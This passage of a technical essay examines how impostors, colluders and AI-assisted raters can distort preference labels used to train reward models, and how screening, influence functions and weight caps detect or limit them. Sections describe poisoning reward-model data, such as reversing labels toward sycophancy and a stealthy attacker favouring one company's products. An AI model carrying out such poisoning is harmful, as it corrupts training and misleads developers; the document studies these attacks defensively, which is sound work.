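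Prescreening flagged more than twice as many people as the trap questions for a similar benefit, which suggests that it removed many honest respondents. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no record of who answered honestly. Both methods flagged Hispanic respondents much more often than white ones, by 22 percentage points for trap questions and 19 for prescreening. Pew attributes this to insincere people claiming to be Hispanic rather than to careless answers from real Hispanic respondents. A developer who sees a similar pattern can't tell from the flag rate alone whether a check is removing impostors or genuine members.

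Removing bogus respondents can make a result less accurate. Trump won the 2024 election by about two points, but the sample had him tied with Harris at 48% each before screening and behind her by 3 to 7 points afterwards. The bogus respondents had mostly said they voted for Trump, whichever name came first, which had hidden a lean towards Harris among the others. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents mostly said they had voted for Biden, so they may just name the winner. Raters who always chose the most conventional-looking answer would be equally hard to detect by changing the order of the answers.

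The survey took place before AI agents that could complete surveys were widely available, and Pew classified only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated. Trap questions will probably work less well against such agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that agents can now pass nearly all the usual quality checks and that careful, coherent answers are no longer reliable evidence of good data.

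### What proof of identity can show

Voter-file matching failed partly because honest people were less willing to give their names and addresses. Pew found that only 3% of those who declined had said yes to at least ten of the 15 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The request was itself a yes-or-no question, so the habit of saying yes may have contributed to the difference.

The matching step then did little to remove the bogus respondents who had agreed, since the figure among people with a matching record was still 12%. Some bogus respondents had given details that matched a registered voter's record, though not necessarily their own. A verified identity is therefore not evidence that someone's answers are sincere.

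Many groups with few raters have no document that proves membership. A passport shows age and nationality but not religion, sexual orientation or the dialect someone speaks at home. A developer who needs young raters can reasonably ask for a date of birth. For a religious group, a passport would only confirm that the rater is a real person, and a short conversation with another member might be better evidence of membership.

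People also trade worker accounts for AI training, including accounts whose owners have passed an identity check. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups used for this trade. They found offers of accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, and on others including Prolific. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the name of a supposed Spanish resident, connecting through a Spanish home internet address to hide his location. The reporters stopped when he needed the resident to upload photo identification.

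The reporters also posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. One man replied that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. These are sellers' and workers' own claims, and some of the trade is a scam. The reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for suspicious behaviour. One manager of a team in Kenya complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts.

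Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 other checks. This is the vendor's own description and doesn't measure how many rented accounts the checks catch. To catch them, a platform has to check identity again during the work, for instance by comparing a video of the rater's face with the original ID document.

Repeated checks reduce raters' privacy. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. They also allege that workers repeatedly had to submit identity documents and face videos without explanation.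 Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

A developer can limit the intrusion by having a separate company check each document, report only whether the rater passed, and then delete the copy. Raters should know before they accept the job what the checks involve and how often they will happen.

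### Checking behaviour during the work

AI use is also a problem among people who train AI systems. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI lost their jobs after using AI tools. Platforms' checks don't fit preference labelling well. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector for AI use examines only free text.

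The same study suggests checking each worker over time, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A developer who picked ten of the study's workers at random would have a 40% chance of including at least one from that 5%. In a scarce group of ten, each worker from that 5% would hold a tenth of the group's weight. The danger is limited, though, because the study's figures imply that even these workers used ChatGPT for only about one submission in 18 on average.

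Copying and pasting can reveal some AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. A rater who only chooses between two answers has nothing to paste, but may still copy both answers into a chatbot. Copying alone is weak evidence, since a careful rater might copy a sentence to check a fact. Tracking it also misses raters who take screenshots instead.

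Other common checks did badly in the same experiment. Suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, so a check for unusually fast work would have missed them. When the researchers disabled pasting on MTurk, at least 27% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. A comprehension question was more informative, since 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. But dismissing everyone who got it wrong would exclude about one in ten of the apparently honest participants.

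A developer can also test each rater's consistency by showing some comparisons twice, several days apart, and swapping the positions of the two answers the second time. Someone who chooses at random will pick the same answer half the time, and someone who always picks the left-hand answer will never pick the same one twice. Suppose a careful rater repeats 85% of choices. If the developer repeats 20 comparisons and requires 14 consistent choices, about 6% of random choosers will pass and 2% of careful raters will fail. Requiring 16 passes fewer than 1% of random choosers but fails 17% of careful raters.

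This test compares each rater's answers only with that rater's other answers, so it doesn't penalise anyone for holding a minority view. It won't catch a consistent attacker, or a rater who has the same chatbot label every comparison. Detecting them requires statistical analysis of the finished labels.

### When screening removes genuine members

Careless screening can concentrate influence without removing any impostors. In the pool of 1,000, each of the ten genuine members holds 1% of the total weight. If a screening method wrongly removes four of them and nobody else, each of the other six holds 1.67%. Their representativeness weight rises from 10 to 16.6, and the effective sample size falls from 550 to 402.

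When there are impostors, the result depends on how well the method separates them from genuine members. If it removes a fraction $s$ of the impostors and a fraction $f$ of the genuine members, it multiplies the ratio of impostors to genuine members by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

Screening therefore reduces the impostors' share of the group's weight only if $s$ is larger than $f$. The table starts with ten genuine members and ten impostors, who together hold a tenth of the total weight.

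| Impostors removed | Genuine members removed | People left in the group | Impostors' share of the group's weight | Each person's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 10% | 11 | 18% | 0.91% |
| 80% | 40% | 8 | 25% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 50% | 0.83% |
| 20% | 40% | 14 | 57% | 0.71% |

Each impostor who gets past the screening gains influence, even when the screening works well. In the second row, two impostors remain, and each has nearly twice as much weight as before.

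Voter-file matching resembles the last row. By a rough calculation from Pew's figures, it would have removed about 40% of the people who said yes to ten or more questions and about 66% of everyone else, raising the ratio of the first group to the second by about 80%.

False positives may also be more common in the scarce group than in the rest of the pool. Voter files omit many unregistered people. A check for duplicate internet addresses can flag relatives who share a connection, and a check for AI-generated text can flag someone who uses a chatbot to correct writing in a second language. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that an AI-text detector gives only a probability and can't replace human judgement.

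With only ten people, someone can review each case by hand. Before removing a heavily weighted rater, the developer should look for a second, unrelated sign of a problem and give the rater a chance to explain. It should also record how many people each check removes from each group, then recalculate the weights. Without that record, a reviewer who sees six members with a weight of 16.6 won't know that the group once had ten.

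### Recruiting more members instead of raising weights

A weight of 10 already gives the ten raters their group's tenth of the influence. A higher weight would give the group more than its share without adding anyone else's views. Recruiting another 40 genuine members, for a pool of 1,040, would keep the group's share at a tenth but divide it among 50 people.

| | 10 genuine members | 50 genuine members |
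|---|---|---|
| Weight of each member | 10 | 2.1 |
| Each member's share of all weight | 1% | 0.2% |
| Effective sample size | 550 of 1,000 | 982 of 1,040 |
| Margin of error on a question that divides the group evenly | about 31 points | about 14 points |
| Weight held by three impostors who join | 2.3% | 0.57% |
| Each member's share if screening wrongly removes four | 1.67% | 0.22% |

A larger group also reduces impostors' influence on narrow topics. On questions about the group's religion, two impostors among six heavily weighted raters held 24% of the weight. If members of the larger group rated these questions at the same rate, there would be 30 raters, and two impostors among them would hold about 5%.

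Probability sampling, which contacts people at random from a list such as all home addresses, protects better against fraud because impostors can't volunteer. Pew describes polls recruited this way as generally immune to bogus respondents. But if everyone is equally willing to take part, finding 50 members of a group takes about 500 participants when the group is 10% of the population and about 5,000 when it is 1%. Some who qualify will answer a short questionnaire but won't want to spend hours comparing chatbot answers.

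Community organisations can find group members by contacting far fewer people, and may know them well enough to vouch for them when no document proves membership. However, people who belong to a religious association may be more devout than others of the same faith, and an organisation with a stake in the result could coach the people it sends. Using several unconnected organisations limits both problems. If five organisations each supplied ten of the 50 raters, one that coached all ten of its raters would control 2% of the total weight.

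Extra raters need not cost much. Raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset cost $28 to $90 an hour, so ten hours' work from each of 40 more people would cost $11,200 to $36,000. If all 50 raters instead shared the comparisons that the original ten would have judged, the extra cost would be mainly for recruiting and checking people. But each person would then supply fewer labels, which would make unusual behaviour harder to spot.

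Sharing the work also reduces the burden on each member. In a small community, the same few people may get requests from many developers, and if fraud makes developers suspicious of their group, they may face more checks than other raters. A developer can reduce that unfairness by giving all raters the same basic checks and paying them for the time. It can reserve closer checks for anyone whose share of the weight exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of group. With a threshold of 0.5%, all ten raters in the original group would face the closer checks, but none of the 50 would.

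## Finding the raters on whom the result depends

Even after careful screening, a few raters may have enough influence to decide a result. After collecting the labels, a developer can measure this influence by deleting a rater's labels and refitting the model. Statisticians also have quick approximations for models that take a lot of computation to refit. These tests can show which raters a result depends on, but not whether those raters are honest.

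### Deleting raters from a close vote

Suppose all 1,000 raters compare two answers, and 52% of the weight favours answer A. Seven of the ten heavily weighted raters and 495 of the other 990 prefer A. Their weights add up to $7 \times 10 + 495 \times 0.909 = 520$, which leaves 480 for B.

A leads by 40, and deleting one of its supporters reduces the lead by that person's weight. Deleting four heavily weighted supporters produces a tie, and deleting a fifth leaves A with 470 against B's 480, so B ranks higher. Reversing the result by deleting ordinary supporters would take 45 people, because 44 have a combined weight of exactly 40, which would only tie the result. The ranking therefore depends on five people, or 0.5% of the pool. The best-fitting score gap changes only from 0.08 in favour of A to 0.02 in favour of B.

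This calculation leaves everyone else's weight unchanged. If the developer recalculates the representativeness weights after the deletion, the raters left in the group share its full tenth of the total weight. In this example B still wins, with 51%. But suppose A had won the same 52% with the support of all ten heavily weighted raters and 462 of the others. If the developer deleted five of the ten and recalculated, the other five would each have twice the weight, and A would still have 52%. The result would look secure even though it depended on a handful of people who happened to agree. Fixed weights are better for measuring the influence of the labels the developer used, while recalculated weights show what would have happened if the developer had never hired the deleted raters.

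A leave-one-rater-out test deletes each rater in turn. With fixed weights, deleting one heavily weighted supporter of A lowers the score gap from 0.080 to 0.061, eleven times the effect of deleting an ordinary supporter. The test is quick for a single vote, but running it on a large reward model would require training 1,000 more models.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Leverage is one of two things that determine how much a fitted model changes when a data point is removed. It measures how strongly the point can pull the fit towards itself. In linear regression, it is the amount by which the fitted value at a point rises when the observed value there rises by one. In a weighted vote, a rater's leverage is their share of the weight, so each of the ten has a leverage of 1%. A rater's leverage can be far higher on a topic that few people have judged.

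The other is the residual, the difference between what the model predicts and what the rater chose. A high-leverage rater whose choices the model would have predicted anyway may change little. Cook's distance, a standard measure from the 1970s, combines the two. For data point $i$ in a linear regression it is

$$D_i = \frac{r_i^2}{p\,s^2} \cdot \frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual, $h_i$ the leverage, $p$ the number of fitted parameters and $s^2$ the variance of the residuals. It measures how far all the model's predictions move when the point is gone, but not in which direction.

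An influence function estimates the change in one chosen result, such as the score gap between two answers, and gives its direction. It works from the slope and curvature of the training loss. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be rater $i$'s average Bradley–Terry loss and $w_i$ the rater's weight. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$. At that minimum the raters' weighted gradients cancel out:

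$$\sum_i w_i g_i = 0, \qquad g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Deleting rater $i$ removes $w_i g_i$ from the sum and leaves a gradient of $-w_i g_i$. The parameters must then move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature $H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\hat\theta)$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters change. To a first approximation,

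$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx w_i H^{-1} g_i.$$

To estimate the change in a score gap $q$, the developer multiplies by the gradient of that gap, which gives $w_i \nabla q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$. This estimate is proportional to the rater's weight $w_i$, so if two raters gave the same labels on the same comparisons and one has eleven times the weight, that rater's estimated effect is eleven times as large.

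The example has only one parameter, the score gap, and the curvature is $1{,}000 \times 0.52 \times 0.48 = 249.6$. Each supporter of A has a gradient of $-0.48$. Deleting a supporter with a weight of 10 therefore changes the gap by an estimated $-4.8/249.6 = -0.0192$, very close to the true change of $-0.0194$.

The estimate is too small because deleting a rater also removes some of the curvature. For a rater with a single label, dividing the estimate by $1 - h_i$ corrects most of the error. For a rater with many labels, the developer can subtract that rater's contribution from $H$ before inverting it. The correction is negligible at a leverage of 1% but large when one person dominates a topic.

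Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested a correction of this kind on five classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds. They deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model to measure the effect. The uncorrected estimates of this effect were usually too small, especially when the model had about as many parameters as examples, while the corrected estimates were close to the measured effect. In another test, they added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, and the uncorrected method again underestimated the effect of removing it. A developer using the uncorrected method to look for poisoned labels could therefore miss some of the most harmful ones.

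### Finding the smallest set that changes a conclusion

Testing raters one at a time won't show that five of them together decide a result. Trying every possible set of five isn't practical either, because 1,000 raters form about 8 trillion of them. A shortcut comes from economics, where Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, wanted to know whether a study's conclusion depended on a tiny part of its data. Applied to raters, their method has four steps:

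1. Express the conclusion as a number, such as the score gap between A and B.
2. Use influence functions to estimate how much deleting each rater would change that number.
3. Rank the raters by how far their deletion would push the number towards the opposite conclusion, and add up the estimates from the top until the total is large enough to reverse it.
4. Delete those raters together and refit the model.

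In the example, the first four deletions have a total estimated effect of $-0.077$, just short of cancelling the gap of 0.080. The fifth brings the total to $-0.096$, so the method correctly selects five people. If the final refit changes the conclusion, the developer can be certain that it depends on those raters, but if the conclusion survives, deleting a different small set might still overturn it.

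In a study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that one observation among 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. They show that such fragility can arise even with a correct model and no extreme values, whenever the effect is small compared with the noise. They advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

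In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rankings of language models. Most of these rankings come from websites where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one score per language model. The table shows how many votes the researchers had to delete to swap first and second place, with professional basketball games for comparison.

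| Ranking | Deleted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Deleting votes at random had far less effect. Removing a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575 of them, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. In both of the decisive votes, a visitor had preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to that of one of the top two. GPT-5.1 predicted that a typical user would have chosen the other answer each time, but an unusual vote isn't necessarily dishonest.

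The ranking was fragile mainly because the leading models had almost equal scores. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because expert judges compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be fragile even when nobody has tampered with it.

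The test took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. A reward model is harder to test because it scores individual answers rather than a short list of competitors. The study also deleted individual votes, all weighted equally, whereas a developer worried about impostors needs to delete all of a rater's votes at once.

### Influence functions on human feedback

The most direct test on a reward model comes from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a model based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version they first reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then estimated how much each label worsened the model's predictions on a small validation set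 of trusted comparisons.

Accuracy here is the chance that a reversed label gets a worse score than an untouched one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Influence functions achieved 80% for the length bias and 71% for sycophancy. Standard statistical detectors, which look for unusual examples or uncertain predictions, reached about 60%. Influence functions also beat GPT-4o, which judged the answers directly, by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on sycophancy at the same rate of false alarms.

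For 100,000 comparisons, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds. An earlier method needed 28.8 hours. A developer who has stored the compressed gradients can therefore test many different results quickly.

The researchers also applied the method to the original data. Using a validation set of concise, helpful answers, it flagged the 100 labels that looked most harmful. Human reviewers judged 47 of these to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among 100 labels chosen at random, 13 were wrong. The method was good at finding mistakes, but deleting all 100 flagged labels would have removed 38 correct ones.

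Removing the worst-scoring labels may not improve the reward model much. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed 10% of the examples from a dataset of preferences between summaries, and the retrained model's accuracy rose by 1.5%.

The choice of validation set largely determines which labels look harmful. When Min and colleagues drew the validation set from a different dataset, detection of the length bias fell from 80% to 62%. They also simulated a novice rater who used the scores to adopt an expert's priorities, and the novice's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. This is useful if the expert is right, but if the validation labels come mostly from the majority, sincere labels from a scarce group will look harmful wherever they differ from the majority's. A developer needs a separate validation set from verified members of the group,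 and 50 comparisons may be enough, since Min and colleagues got accurate results with that many.

### Accuracy in large neural networks

The formula for influence assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop training a neural network before that, and the loss may not curve the way the formula requires. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores are still useful. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could pick out those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and the task.

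Other tests give mixed results on how useful the approach is. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The influence of a group is even harder to estimate. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), an image classifier trained on examples chosen by ordinary influence scores did worse than one trained on a random selection. The scores had favoured similar examples and left out whole categories of image.

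Even the true effect of a deletion is hard to measure, because training the same network twice on the same data gives slightly different results. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure 50 deletions reliably in a small version of GPT-2. It repeated the experiment 50 times, each time training one model on all the data and 50 models each with a different example missing.

A compromise that takes less compute is to refit only the final layer of the trained reward model and keep the rest fixed. That layer is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with fixed features, for which the approximations work much better. Rubinstein and Hopkins ran most of their tests on classifiers of this kind. Refitting usually takes minutes at most, but it misses any effect a rater had on the rest of the network.

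### A procedure for whole raters

A developer can combine these methods, using the quick estimates to choose which raters to examine and full retraining to confirm the result.

1. **Choose the results to test.** These should include the overall ranking of typical answers and separate measures for each sensitive topic, especially topics that concern the heavily weighted group.
2. **Score each rater.** Add up the estimated effects of all the rater's labels, including the representativeness weight. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a similar calculation for sources of training text, but averages over at most five documents per source. A sample that small could easily miss a rater who misbehaves on one topic.
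3. **Score pairs and clusters.** Delete raters together if they came through the same supplier, share payment details or a device, or push the model in the same direction.
4. **Retrain without the top cases.** Use the same random seeds with and without the suspected raters, and compare the change with that from deleting randomly chosen raters of the same total weight.

Retraining for four suspected sets, four random sets and the full pool, with five seeds each, would take 45 runs. That is a lot of compute for a large model, but far less than testing every rater would take.

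Within the scarce group, the developer can test every possible cluster instead of relying on approximations. Ten people form only 1,023 possible sets, counting each person alone and all ten together. At one minute per refit of the final layer, testing them all would take about 17 hours. The search would still miss colluders who had accomplices among the other 990 raters.

### Colluders who hide one another

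When several raters give the same labels, deleting any one of them may change little because the others still support the same result. Statisticians call this masking. In the earlier example of 30 raters judging answers about the group's religion, six raters held 73% of the weight. If those six collude to support answer B and 18 of the other 24 prefer A, A has 20% of the weighted vote.

Deleting one colluder raises A's share only to 23%. Adding up six such changes would predict a share of 37%, so B would still appear to win. But deleting all six raises A's share to 75%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the general formula for linear regression. If $c$ identical data points each have leverage $h$, deleting all of them changes the result by

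$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as deleting one. Here $c$ is 6 and $h$ is 0.122, so the joint effect is about 20 times the individual one. The ratio grows without limit as the colluders' combined leverage approaches one.

Stepwise deletion often solves this problem. The developer deletes the most influential rater, refits the model, recalculates the remaining raters' influence and repeats. In the example, A's share rises from 20% to 23%, 26%, 32%, 39% and then 51%, so the result reverses at the fifth deletion.

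*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a regression with 1,000 ordinary points and a distant cluster of ten that turned a downward slope into an upward one. Methods that added up individual effects selected a mix of cluster points and ordinary ones, and deleting those points didn't restore the downward slope. Stepwise deletion found all ten cluster points. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 points, stepwise deletion took a little over a minute, while the simpler methods took a fraction of a second.

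Stepwise deletion can fail too. Hu and colleagues prove that it fails when the most influential individual isn't a member of the most influential set, because it never undoes its first deletion. An honest rater with unusual opinions could be that individual and draw attention away from a group of colluders. Huang, Burt and colleagues found no failures of this kind in realistic data, but colluders may deliberately arrange their labels to cause one.

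A single rater can also go undetected because their influence is too large. If one point is extreme enough, the fitted line passes so close to it that its residual is almost zero. Huang, Burt and colleagues show that the point's uncorrected influence score can then also be close to zero, even though removing the point would reverse the slope. A heavily weighted rater could get a misleadingly low score in the same way if the reward model has memorised their labels. The developer should therefore check leverage separately and refit the model without any rater who has a large share of the weight on a topic, whatever their influence score.

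### An attacker who stays near the group average

Suppose an attacker with a weight of 10 judges 100 comparisons, answers 95 as an honest member would, and favours one company's products in the other five. A test of average agreement with the group would not flag the attacker. The attacker's influence on the model's general behaviour would also look much like that of any other heavily weighted rater.

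The attack is easier to see in a test limited to that company. If 20 ordinary raters judged the same five comparisons, the attacker would hold 35% of the weight on them, and removing their labels could noticeably change the scores. But the developer has to think of testing that company. It would help to sort each rater's labels by topic and look for topics where that rater's influence is unusually high, although with many topics some honest raters will stand out by chance.

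An even more careful attacker could favour the company only when honest members of the group were already divided. Those labels would look the same as honest ones, and the attacker would have no more influence than any member who honestly held that opinion. One such person can do limited damage, but several could decide most of the close comparisons. The developer should compare each rater with the average of the *other* members, because three impostors in a group of 13 will already have moved the group's average towards themselves.

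### Telling dissent from fraud

Influence functions tend to give high scores to people in the minority. On a comparison where 90% of the weight favours A, the model predicts A with 90% probability, so a supporter of B has nine times the influence score of a supporter of A with the same weight. A sincere dissenter from a group with few raters has both a large weight and a large residual, which is what a developer would expect of an attacker.

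The formula uses a rater's weight, comparisons and choices, but not their reasons, so an honest member and an impostor with the same weight who give the same labels on the same comparisons will always get the same score. Improving the approximation cannot remove this ambiguity.

Some models of rater behaviour make the problem worse because they don't allow for sincere disagreement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that on each comparison a rater either judges carefully or effectively chooses at random. All careful raters have the same probability of preferring a given answer, so a rater with consistently different values can only look careless. By contrast, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats differences between annotators as a lasting part of how each person judges, and trains a separate set of model parameters on each annotator's labels and explanations.

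Repeating comparisons can separate dissent from carelessness, but not from a consistent attack. The developer needs evidence from outside the labels to tell dissent from an attack. Several accounts with the same payment details would be a strong reason for suspicion, as would a sudden change in an account's ratings after it changed hands. The rater's explanations can also help, particularly if a verified member of the group reads them without knowing which answers the developer hoped would win.

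Suppose an influence test flags 80% of impostors and 20% of genuine members. In a group of ten genuine members and one impostor, it would flag an average of two genuine members and 0.8 impostors. Only 29% of the people it flagged would be impostors, so dismissing all of them would mostly remove genuine members.

A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. If the investigation finds nothing, the developer should keep the labels and record that the ranking depends on, say, five people. Recruiting more members of the group or using a training method that limits each rater's influence in advance would reduce that dependence, whether or not the five are honest.

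## Capping weights and borrowing strength from other raters

A developer who can't recruit more members of a scarce group can still limit how much depends on the few it has, either by capping their weights or by combining their answers with those of similar raters. Both methods reduce the group's influence. In the pool of 1,000, a cap of 5 lowers the ten raters' combined share of the weight from 10% to about 5.3%. The cap also lowers the share of the total weight that impostors could hold, but not their share of the weight within the group. Combining answers, unlike a cap, also protects the group's own result, but it weakens honest disagreement in the same way that it weakens fraud.

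### How a weight cap works

A weight cap replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. Survey statisticians call this trimming. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, give the usual formula, where $w_0$ is the cap:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} w_0 & \text{if } w_i \ge w_0 \\ \gamma w_i & \text{if } w_i < w_0 \end{cases}$$

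The factor $\gamma$ raises the other weights so that the total stays the same, though statisticians often skip this step by setting $\gamma = 1$. With a cap of 5 and $\gamma = 1$, the ten raters have a total weight of 50 and the other 990 have 900, so the ten hold 50/950, or 5.3%. If the developer redistributes the excess, the ten hold exactly 5%.

Either way, the majority gains what the ten lose. The excess can't go to other members of the group, because all ten are already at the cap. Some agencies readjust the weights to population totals after trimming, but here that would restore the weight of 10, because ten people with a weight of at most 5 can't make up a tenth of a pool of 1,000.

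### How survey agencies choose the limit

There is no standard limit on weights. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke, in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*, reviewed six large surveys and found that five trimmed their weights, mostly at a multiple of the mean, the median or an ideal weight. The documentation generally gave no reason for preferring one rule to another. The table applies several agencies' rules to the main example, leaving the other 990 weights unchanged.

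| Rule | Used by | Cap in the example | Group's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the mean | American National Election Studies | 5.0 | 5.3% |
| 3.5 times the median, times the square root of the design effect | PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills | 4.3 | 4.5% |
| 4 times the mean | European Social Survey | 4.0 | 4.3% |
| 3.5 times the median | NAEP, a US school assessment (public schools) | 3.2 | 3.4% |
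| 99th percentile | Pew Research Center | about 1.0 | 1.1% |
| Median plus a multiple of the interquartile range | National Adult Tobacco Survey (US) | 0.9 | 1.0% |

The last two rules remove nearly all of the weighting. In the example, the weights at the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0.909, so the interquartile range is zero and the cap equals the median. The percentile rule is erratic because its effect depends on the heavily weighted group's share of the pool. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes trimming at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the loss of precision, which makes sense when raking on many attributes has spread the weights out smoothly. But here the ten raters are exactly the top 1% of the pool. If three impostors join them, the group becomes 1.3% of the pool, the 99th percentile is the group's own weight of 7.7, and the rule no longer trims anyone.

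These agencies trim mainly to remove accidental extremes. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues explain that weights aren't outliers when a group has large ones by design, and that statisticians trim separately within each such group. NCES's *Trimming of student weights for the 2017 assessment* describes caps of 4.5 or 5.5 times the median within groups of private schools. This kind of rule would trim nobody in the scarce group, where everyone has a weight of 10. It would preserve the group's representation but give no protection against impostors.

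DeBell and Krosnick (2009), in *Computing Weights for American National Election Study Survey Data*, recommend capping weights at about five times the mean, but warn that if most of the capped people share a characteristic, the cap will probably bias the results on that characteristic. In that case, they advise raising the cap to 6, 7 or 8 times the mean, using the lowest one that removes or minimises the effect. In the example, all ten capped raters share the characteristic that the weights are meant to correct, and even a cap of 8 times the mean would leave their group with 8.2% of the weight instead of 10%.

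A weight of 10 is high by polling standards. In YouGov's *Havana Syndrome poll results* (2025), a survey of 1,145 US adults, the largest weight was 5.6 times the mean. The respondent with that weight held about 0.5% of the total, half the share of each of the ten raters.

### Bias, variance and exposure

Statisticians justify trimming as a trade between bias and variance. A cap biases the result towards the majority because it gives the scarce group less than its share. It also reduces the variance because the result depends less on who happened to be among the ten. The usual measure of total error combines them:

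$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

When some raters may be impostors, the developer should also consider exposure, the share of the total weight that a given number of impostors would hold. Variance describes chance differences between honest samples, so it doesn't account for impostors who all push toward the same result.

Suppose 30% of the majority prefer answer B. The next table shows the total error in B's estimated share of the population, measured as root mean squared error. Two columns assume everyone is honest, with 40% of the scarce group preferring B in one and 70% in the other. The last column adds three impostors.

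| Cap | Group's share of all weight | Error if the group differs by 10 points | Error if the group differs by 40 points | Weight held by three impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.3% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.0% |
| Equal weights | 1.0% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.3% |

Capping weights at 3 to 5 reduces exposure to manipulation. It also reduces error if the group's views are close to the majority's, but increases error if they are far apart. A cap of 5 stops improving accuracy when the difference reaches about 27 points. Ten people are too few to show which case applies, because the margin of error on their answers is about 31 points.

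The statistician Frank Potter proposed estimating the mean squared error at each possible cap and choosing the cap with the lowest error. This method needs a separate cap for every question, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a preference dataset has thousands. It also treats the uncapped result as unbiased, which is wrong if the group contains impostors.

Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tested four trimming rules on 1,000 samples of US census districts. Trimming reduced the error for three of five variables, which were weakly correlated with the weights. For the more strongly correlated variables, it could increase the error. This matters for reward models because a developer gives a group of raters extra weight when it expects their opinions to differ from the majority's, and trimming is most harmful when they do.

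The choice of rule for trimming weights may hardly matter in an ordinary survey. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues compared three rules in 11 countries and found that they changed average numeracy scores, which were around 250, by less than 0.1. But the samples had at least 5,000 people and the rules trimmed few of their weights, so these results are a poor guide to a cap that halves the influence of an entire group.

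### What a cap leaves unprotected

With three impostors in the group, a cap of 5 reduces their influence on the overall result by lowering their share of the total weight from 2.3% to about 1.6%. But the cap applies equally to all 13 apparent members, so the impostors still hold 23% of the group's weight, and the estimate of the group's preferences is just as distorted as before.

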